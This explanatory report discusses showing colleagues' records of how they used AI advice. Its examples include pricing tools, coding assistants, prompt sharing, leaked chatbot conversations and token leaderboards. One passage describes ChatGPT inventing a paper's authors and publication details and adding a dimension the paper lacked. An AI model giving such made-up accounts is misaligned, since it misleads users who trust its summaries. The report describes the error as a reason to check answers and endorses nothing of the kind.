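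People who accept the AI's advice have an incentive to exaggerate how much they checked it. In Almog's study, each worker finished a first job by choosing one quality for the company to praise in feedback that future employers could read. Confidence in their own judgment was chosen by 11.9% of workers when the feedback wouldn't reveal how much they had relied on the AI, and by 25.8% when they thought it would. The instructions had warned them that heavy reliance might concern employers, which probably increased the effect. Still, if colleagues can see that someone accepted the AI's price, a comment like "I checked this myself and agree" is an easy way to look independent.

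Defensible comments can be true, and having to explain a decision can make a seller notice that she has no good reason for it. The display needs comments that readers can check. A seller who writes that the client has frozen its budget until spring takes a bigger risk than one who mentions an important relationship, because a colleague can phone the client and find out.

Replies from readers might also help. The recruiters in the field research improved the AI's results by answering hiring managers' questions and criticisms. The loan officers rarely got that chance, because customers who found a decision confusing or unsatisfactory often just left. People who comment on a display that doesn't allow replies would lack that chance too.

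### Audits, accountability and training

The visibility that makes people cautious also has uses. Interviewees told Ehsan and colleagues that it is currently hard to hold people accountable in bank audits, sales audits and efforts to standardise medical treatment, because nobody can see how individuals reached their decisions. They expected records of those decisions to make it easier to assign responsibility and train newcomers.

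Research outside AI provides some evidence that openness improves work. Bernstein's *Making Transparency Transparent* cites studies in which making activity visible motivated people and helped them share knowledge. *Creating Reciprocal Value Through Operational Transparency* describes two field and two laboratory experiments in food service, in which letting customers and staff see each other improved the quality and efficiency of service.

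Food service is a favourable case, because staff could see the people they were serving and the customers had no say over the staff's careers. A manager who reads the pricing display does have a say over sellers' careers, and she may have no records of her own on it. Showing senior people's decisions, including their failures, would make the exposure more equal. Jess's discount was useful to junior sellers partly because it showed them a senior person's decision.

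Audits and learning tools also require different information. After a cyberattack, investigators need a complete log with names and exact times, but not every analyst needs access to it. A newcomer needs honest reasons for past decisions and reliable information about their outcomes, and can often learn from these without knowing who was responsible. A company could therefore keep a restricted log for investigations and a separate display for colleagues. The display would then do less to hold people accountable, but the log already provides most of that accountability.

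### Ways to reduce the exposure

Some interviewees suggested showing **job titles instead of names**, and SecureCorp did something similar by showing years of experience. Readers can still judge how much weight to give a comment, but they can't call its author for more detail. Being able to do so was one of the better-supported benefits of the display. A button that forwards questions to the anonymous author would restore some of that benefit, as long as the author is free to ignore them. Titles also give little protection in a small group, because everyone in a team of five with one sales director knows who that is.

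Showing totals instead of individual records, such as how many colleagues accepted a recommendation, exposes people less. But it removes their reasons, and with them most of what the AI doesn't already know. The totals that remain are also the type of information most likely to start a cascade of people copying each other. In small groups, totals can still reveal individual decisions, for example when the screen shows that five out of five teammates rejected a price.

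**Limits set by each team.** Interviewees wanted individual teams to decide who sees the records, because teams differ. Of the remedies, this is the closest to the zones of privacy that Bernstein recommends. But restricting records to one team also keeps useful knowledge from others. If only Bob's team can read his comment about the backup data centre, an analyst on another team may close the ports. The company could let Bob approve a version for other teams that leaves out his name.

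Agreement within a team may be hard to get. Almog had planned to state in workers' public feedback whether they had relied on the AI more or less than average. His university's ethics committee feared that this could harm them, so he asked the workers for permission and told them that one objection would remove the information for everybody. About 30% objected, and he removed it. If each employee independently had a 30% chance of objecting, a team of five would agree unanimously only 17% of the time. A majority vote would pass more often, but it would also show the decisions of people who had voted against it. Under either rule, the vote should be secret, since a junior seller may not want to refuse in front of her manager.

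Banning the use of the records in appraisals would take nothing away from readers, because the names, reasons and outcomes would all stay on the screen. But the company would lose a way to reward people who write useful comments, and they have few other reasons to write them. The field study of loan officers and recruiters recommends instead that companies recognise the work of interpreting and questioning AI decisions in performance reviews and promotions. A compromise would be to reward the comments that colleagues found useful, but forbid managers from counting how often someone accepted the AI's advice or turned out to be wrong.

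Employees would also have to trust the ban. A manager who has read about a seller's three lost bids can't forget them at the seller's annual review, even if she tries to be fair. Almog's workers had explicit assurances about how the specialist would judge them, but they still followed the AI less when the specialist could see whether they followed it, which made them less accurate. A ban would remove the threat to people's pay and jobs, but they would still care what their colleagues think.

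## Does the idea work for chatbots and coding assistants?

SalesCorp's tool recommended prices and SecureCorp's recommended firewall changes, so everyone at each company was judging the same kind of advice. Chatbots and coding assistants answer whatever each user types, which makes colleagues' records harder to compare. But users may also need those records more, because these tools run on large language models, AI systems that write text by predicting likely words, and the inner workings of these models are very hard to inspect.

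### Why Ehsan and Riedl recommend records for language models

In *Explainable AI Reloaded*, Ehsan and Riedl describe how one of Ehsan's relatives, a high-school student, asked him in early 2023 whether he could use ChatGPT for his homework. Ehsan tested it by asking for a summary of an academic paper. The summary was coherent, but ChatGPT had made up the authors' names and the publication details. It had also added a cultural dimension to the paper's framework, which had only social and technical ones. Ehsan, who had written the paper, nearly missed this mistake.

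Seeing inside the model would not have helped him. The companies behind the main chatbots don't let users examine the models' parameters, the hundreds of billions of numbers that determine what they write, and most people couldn't interpret the numbers anyway. OpenAI researchers have studied what activates individual neurons in a language model, but Ehsan and Riedl ask how knowing what activates neuron 2142 would help a student with his homework.

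They recommend the four Ws partly because colleagues can write these records without seeing inside the model. But no published experiment appears to have tested whether the records help people judge a language model's answers.

It's also unclear whether a record would have helped Ehsan. Probably nobody else had asked ChatGPT about that paper. A more general warning that ChatGPT invents authors would have made him check the names, but not the number of dimensions.

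Ehsan and Riedl also suggest a method that doesn't need colleagues. Software breaks the user's question into smaller ones whose answers are easier to check, and if the chatbot gets those wrong, the user has a reason to doubt the main answer. They cite research in which this helped people decide which answers to trust. The method tests the current model on the user's own question, but it can't reveal, as a colleague's record could, that the legal department stopped accepting a certain contract clause last month.

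### What a useful record would contain

A seller who reads that Jess rejected a $100 price for Scout knows what Jess rejected, but a note that a colleague rejected a chatbot's answer gives almost no information about that answer. A record for a language model needs more detail for four reasons.

| Difference from a pricing tool | What the record should include |
|---|---|
| People ask their own questions | The prompt (what the user typed), and any files or settings that went with it |
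| Answers change with the wording and from one run to the next | The exact wording, the number of attempts, and how many worked |
| Companies replace models within months | The model version and the date |
| Nobody records how most answers turned out | How the user checked the answer, and the result |

If a colleague writes that the chatbot summarised a contract badly, the chatbot may be at fault, or the colleague may have pasted in only half the contract. Readers can't tell which without seeing her prompt.

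**The number of attempts.** In *The Role of LLMs in Collaborative Software Design* (2026), partners in some pairs typed similar prompts into separate copies of the model so that they could compare the different answers. Participants in *From keywords to semantics* (2025), a study of people searching for datasets, also tried several models and wordings, but inconsistent answers did not increase their trust.

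Variation can make a prompt look much better than it is. Suppose a prompt works 30% of the time, and people try it up to five times and record only whether they ended up with a good answer. If the attempts are independent, the share who succeed is

$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 83\%.$$

A newcomer who reads these records would expect the prompt to work first time, and would be disappointed 70% of the time.

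A company that rents a chatbot may not know when the model has changed, so the software should fill in the model version. Because answers to the same prompt can vary, checking whether a new model still has an old fault requires running the saved prompt several times.

People usually learn whether a sale succeeded, but a chatbot's summary may go into a report without anyone finding out whether it was accurate. The best substitute for a known outcome is a note from the user on how they checked the summary. "I compared all 14 figures with the accounts and two were wrong" is useful, while "looked fine to me" is nearly useless, since an author nearly missed an error about his own paper. Code is easier to check because programmers can run automatic tests on it, although these only catch the faults that someone thought to test for.

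A full record would take much longer to write than the tweet-length comments in SalesCorp's spreadsheet. Software could save the prompt, version and date, so the user would only have to add the check and the reason.

Something similar already exists for teams that develop prompts together. *LLARS* (2026) describes a prompt editor designed with developers, social scientists and practising counsellors. It keeps a history of every change to a prompt, can run one prompt on a whole set of texts, and passes the outputs on for evaluation with their origin attached. The effort makes sense when a team will use the same prompt hundreds of times. Many people are then judging the output of the same process, which is also what made the pricing records useful.

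### What programmers learn from one another

Programmers were sharing experiences of coding assistants online before most offices had a chatbot. In July and August 2022, Cheng, Wang and colleagues interviewed 17 developers who read or posted about these tools on sites such as Reddit and GitHub (*It would work for me too*, 2022). The tools included GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the programmer types.

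The developers wanted to see other people's prompts, results and explanations, preferably from a real project and including the failures. One had watched a video of another assistant, Kite, succeeding and failing, so didn't expect it to write whole files. Another had read that an assistant called Tabnine wrote 20–30% of the code in a file, but stopped using it after finding that it mostly just completed lines. An exaggerated success story can therefore lead to under-reliance as well as over-reliance.

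People often left out the settings that others needed to reproduce a result. Some developers saw claims they couldn't reproduce as misinformation. Good posts also took a lot of work, and one developer stayed up until about 7 a.m. preparing a video.

Many of them also judged code by the votes and badges on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. One pointed out that counting votes can mislead, because a thousand people may approve a piece of code while the two or three commenters who say it has a security hole may be the security specialists.

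The researchers then made mock-ups that added this kind of information to Copilot and showed them to 11 other developers. The mock-ups displayed, next to a suggestion, what percentage of people had accepted, edited or rejected it, and how often the code had later passed tests. They also included likes, a breakdown by job title, and short videos of other people working with Copilot, which the software would record automatically.

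The developers generally liked the idea but disagreed about the percentages. One thought a high acceptance rate was probably a good sign. Another objected that other people's acceptance "doesn't have anything to do with my code", since a suggestion that works for most people may still fail in a particular program. A third was often just experimenting when rejecting suggestions, so those rejections weren't evidence that the code was bad. Several wanted to know why other people had accepted or rejected a suggestion, and how similar those people's problems were to their own.

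One developer said they would "definitely have more trust" in Copilot after seeing that 578 other people had used a suggestion, or at least seen it. A count like this can increase trust without being evidence that the suggestion is good, because most of those people might have ignored it.

The test results are the most promising part of the mock-up because they don't depend on anyone's opinion. But the display only works if many people receive the same suggestion. That is plausible for a common line of code, and much less plausible for newer coding agents, which can work unsupervised for hours and edit large programs. Two developers who give an agent similar tasks will probably get different code, so they would have no shared suggestion to vote on. Their records would have to describe the task and the checks instead.

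Cheng and colleagues describe their work as formative. They made the mock-ups in PowerPoint, and they didn't measure whether anyone's trust came closer to Copilot's real accuracy. Of the 28 participants, 25 were men, and the first group already took part in online discussions, so its members may value such discussions more than most programmers do.

### Sharing prompts with colleagues

More recent research has moved from public websites to small teams. *Show Me Your Prompts!* (Joshi and Yeh, 2026) reviews earlier systems, including CoPrompt and PromptHive. CoPrompt lets people who write data-analysis code see and link to one another's prompts, which helped them understand each other's work. PromptHive is a shared library for teachers who use a language model to write hints for assignments, and it helped them write better prompts. In another system, a co-author's prompt and the AI's answer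 appear as a comment on a shared document. Accepting the answer became a group decision, and participants felt they worked together more effectively.

Joshi and Yeh studied how much to share. Sixteen people, each paired with someone they already knew, wrote short persuasive essays with a language model. One partner wrote while the other watched, and then they swapped. Each pair tried four versions of the editor.

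| What the partner could see | People who ranked it first or second | Ability to follow the partner's thinking (median, out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 16 | 2 |
| A label saying that AI generated the text | 6 of 16 | 3 |
| The prompt and the original text, once the writer had accepted the AI's version | 16 of 16 | 6 |
| Everything, live | 10 of 16 | 7 |

The label had surprisingly little effect. One participant said it "actually increases distrust in the text", because it makes readers suspicious without giving them anything to check. A workplace display that showed only that a colleague had used AI would probably have the same problem.

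Five people thought that seeing prompts could teach them new ways to use the model, and one borrowed a partner's request to make a paragraph more persuasive. But another said that reading a partner's prompt had "hijacked my own thought process". People can therefore copy each other's questions as well as decisions, and a team that copies questions may never find out what a different one would have produced.

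Half of the 16 participants described discomfort about sharing, mostly when the sharing was live. Six worried about what their partner would think of their prompts, though only one admitted to judging a partner's. Five said they might be less comfortable sharing with someone who had power over them, such as a supervisor. The comfort ratings didn't differ significantly between versions, but a study this small could easily miss a moderate difference.

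The pairs had only a few minutes to write and were watching each other, which may have made them more interested in what their partner was doing than colleagues normally are. Joshi and Yeh also didn't measure whether the essays were better or whether partners caught more of the AI's mistakes.

A shared prompt covers only part of the four Ws, because it shows what the writer wanted from the model but not why she accepted the answer. If she asks for three unemployment statistics and pastes them into a report, a colleague can read the prompt and still not know whether she checked the figures. A comment box for recording such checks would fill that gap, and the version favoured in the study could easily include one.

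### When shared conversations became public

Sharing features caused serious problems at three companies in 2025. In April, Meta launched an AI app with a feed where people could "share and explore how others are using AI", and promised that nothing would appear there unless the user chose to post it (Meta, 2025). By June, some users had published conversations by accident, including home addresses and details of court cases, according to SiliconANGLE's *Users of new Meta AI app unknowingly make chatbot logs public* (2025). More than 10,000 people signed the Mozilla Foundation's petition *Meta* (2025), which blamed the app's unclear design. Meta briefly added a compulsory warning screen.

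OpenAI had a similar problem with ChatGPT. People who shared a conversation through a link could also choose to let search engines find it. According to Search Engine Journal, the magazine Fast Company found more than 4,500 shared conversations on Google, some containing names, CVs and confidential work material. OpenAI withdrew the option. Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the feature was meant to help people discover useful conversations but gave them "too many opportunities" to share things by accident (quoted in Willison, 2025).

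Users of Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, seem not to have had even that choice. When they pressed a button to share a conversation, Grok created a link that search engines could also find. The BBC's *Hundreds of thousands of Grok chats exposed in Google results* reported nearly 300,000 conversations on Google, while Forbes counted more than 370,000. Nolan's (2025) *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot* reported that they included medical and psychological questions.

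Meta and OpenAI wanted people to learn from each other's use of AI, which is also the aim of social transparency. Their users had technically agreed to share their conversations, but many evidently didn't understand who could read them. A company that adds a "share with colleagues" button to its chatbot could make the same mistake on a smaller scale, and some employees would mind a manager reading their conversations more than a stranger.

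Removing names protects people less here than it did at SecureCorp. The BBC notes that a prompt can identify its author even when the account details are hidden. Readers need the prompt more than any other part of the record, but it is also the part most likely to contain secrets. A pricing record can consist of just a decision and a comment, whereas a chatbot conversation may include a client's accounts or an employee's health problems.

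Saving whole conversations automatically would therefore save time but risk exposing too much confidential information. It would be better to let the author pick out the relevant part, replace confidential details, and see exactly who will be able to read it before posting. The author should also be able to delete it later. Some of the developers who saw the Copilot mock-ups asked for similar protection, including a reminder not to share passwords for cloud services in the videos.

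### Why a count of use is not a judgment of quality

Some technology companies have displayed a much simpler record, which is how much each employee uses AI. They measure this in tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. In March 2026, Deccan Herald's *Tokenmaxxing* reported, citing two people familiar with the companies, that employees at Meta and OpenAI were competing on internal leaderboards.

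Meta's AI leaderboard ranked the 250 heaviest users and awarded badges such as "Token Legend", according to People Matters' *Meta launches AI leaderboard to track employees, then shuts it down*. Staff used about 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and the top user accounted for 281 billion. Meta closed the leaderboard after someone shared its data outside the company.

Amazon employees told the Financial Times that colleagues were running unnecessary tasks to raise their totals on an internal AI leaderboard, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*. Amazon said the totals didn't affect performance reviews, but one employee said managers were looking at them. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June, Amazon had scrapped its leaderboard, and Meta, Uber and AT&T were limiting how much AI their staff could use.

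There is a case for leaderboards. The Week's *Tokenmaxxing* quotes Sonya Huang, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia Capital, who thinks the most important thing is that employees embrace the technology, and that competing to use it leads them to do so. A count of use is a reasonable measure if a company only wants to know whether people have tried the tool.

A high token count can result from bad answers. If one developer gets working code on the first attempt and uses 4,000 tokens, while another needs five attempts and uses 20,000, the second places higher in a ranking by token use because the AI failed four times. Someone who accepts every answer without reading it can also rank above someone who spends the afternoon checking one.

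A token total doesn't show what people decided, why they decided it, or what happened as a result. Even the summary count on the pricing screen is more informative, because it shows how many people accepted or rejected a recommendation.

The effect of a public ranking also depends on what people's colleagues think of AI. Amazon's staff inflated their use, but in an experiment in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), people gave up some of their own money to punish peers who had used a language model, and punished heavier users more.

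Behavioural psychologists in Human Resources Director's *Amazon’s failed AI token leaderboard shows risk of volume over value* (2026) advise companies to choose the outcomes they care about before they gather such data. For a chatbot, a company could pick 50 accepted answers at random each month and ask someone other than the original user to check them. If 40 were correct, the true share of accepted answers that are correct would probably be between about 67% and 89%. This estimate is rough, but it measures quality, and the checkers' notes on the ten wrong answers would give colleagues specific mistakes to look out for.
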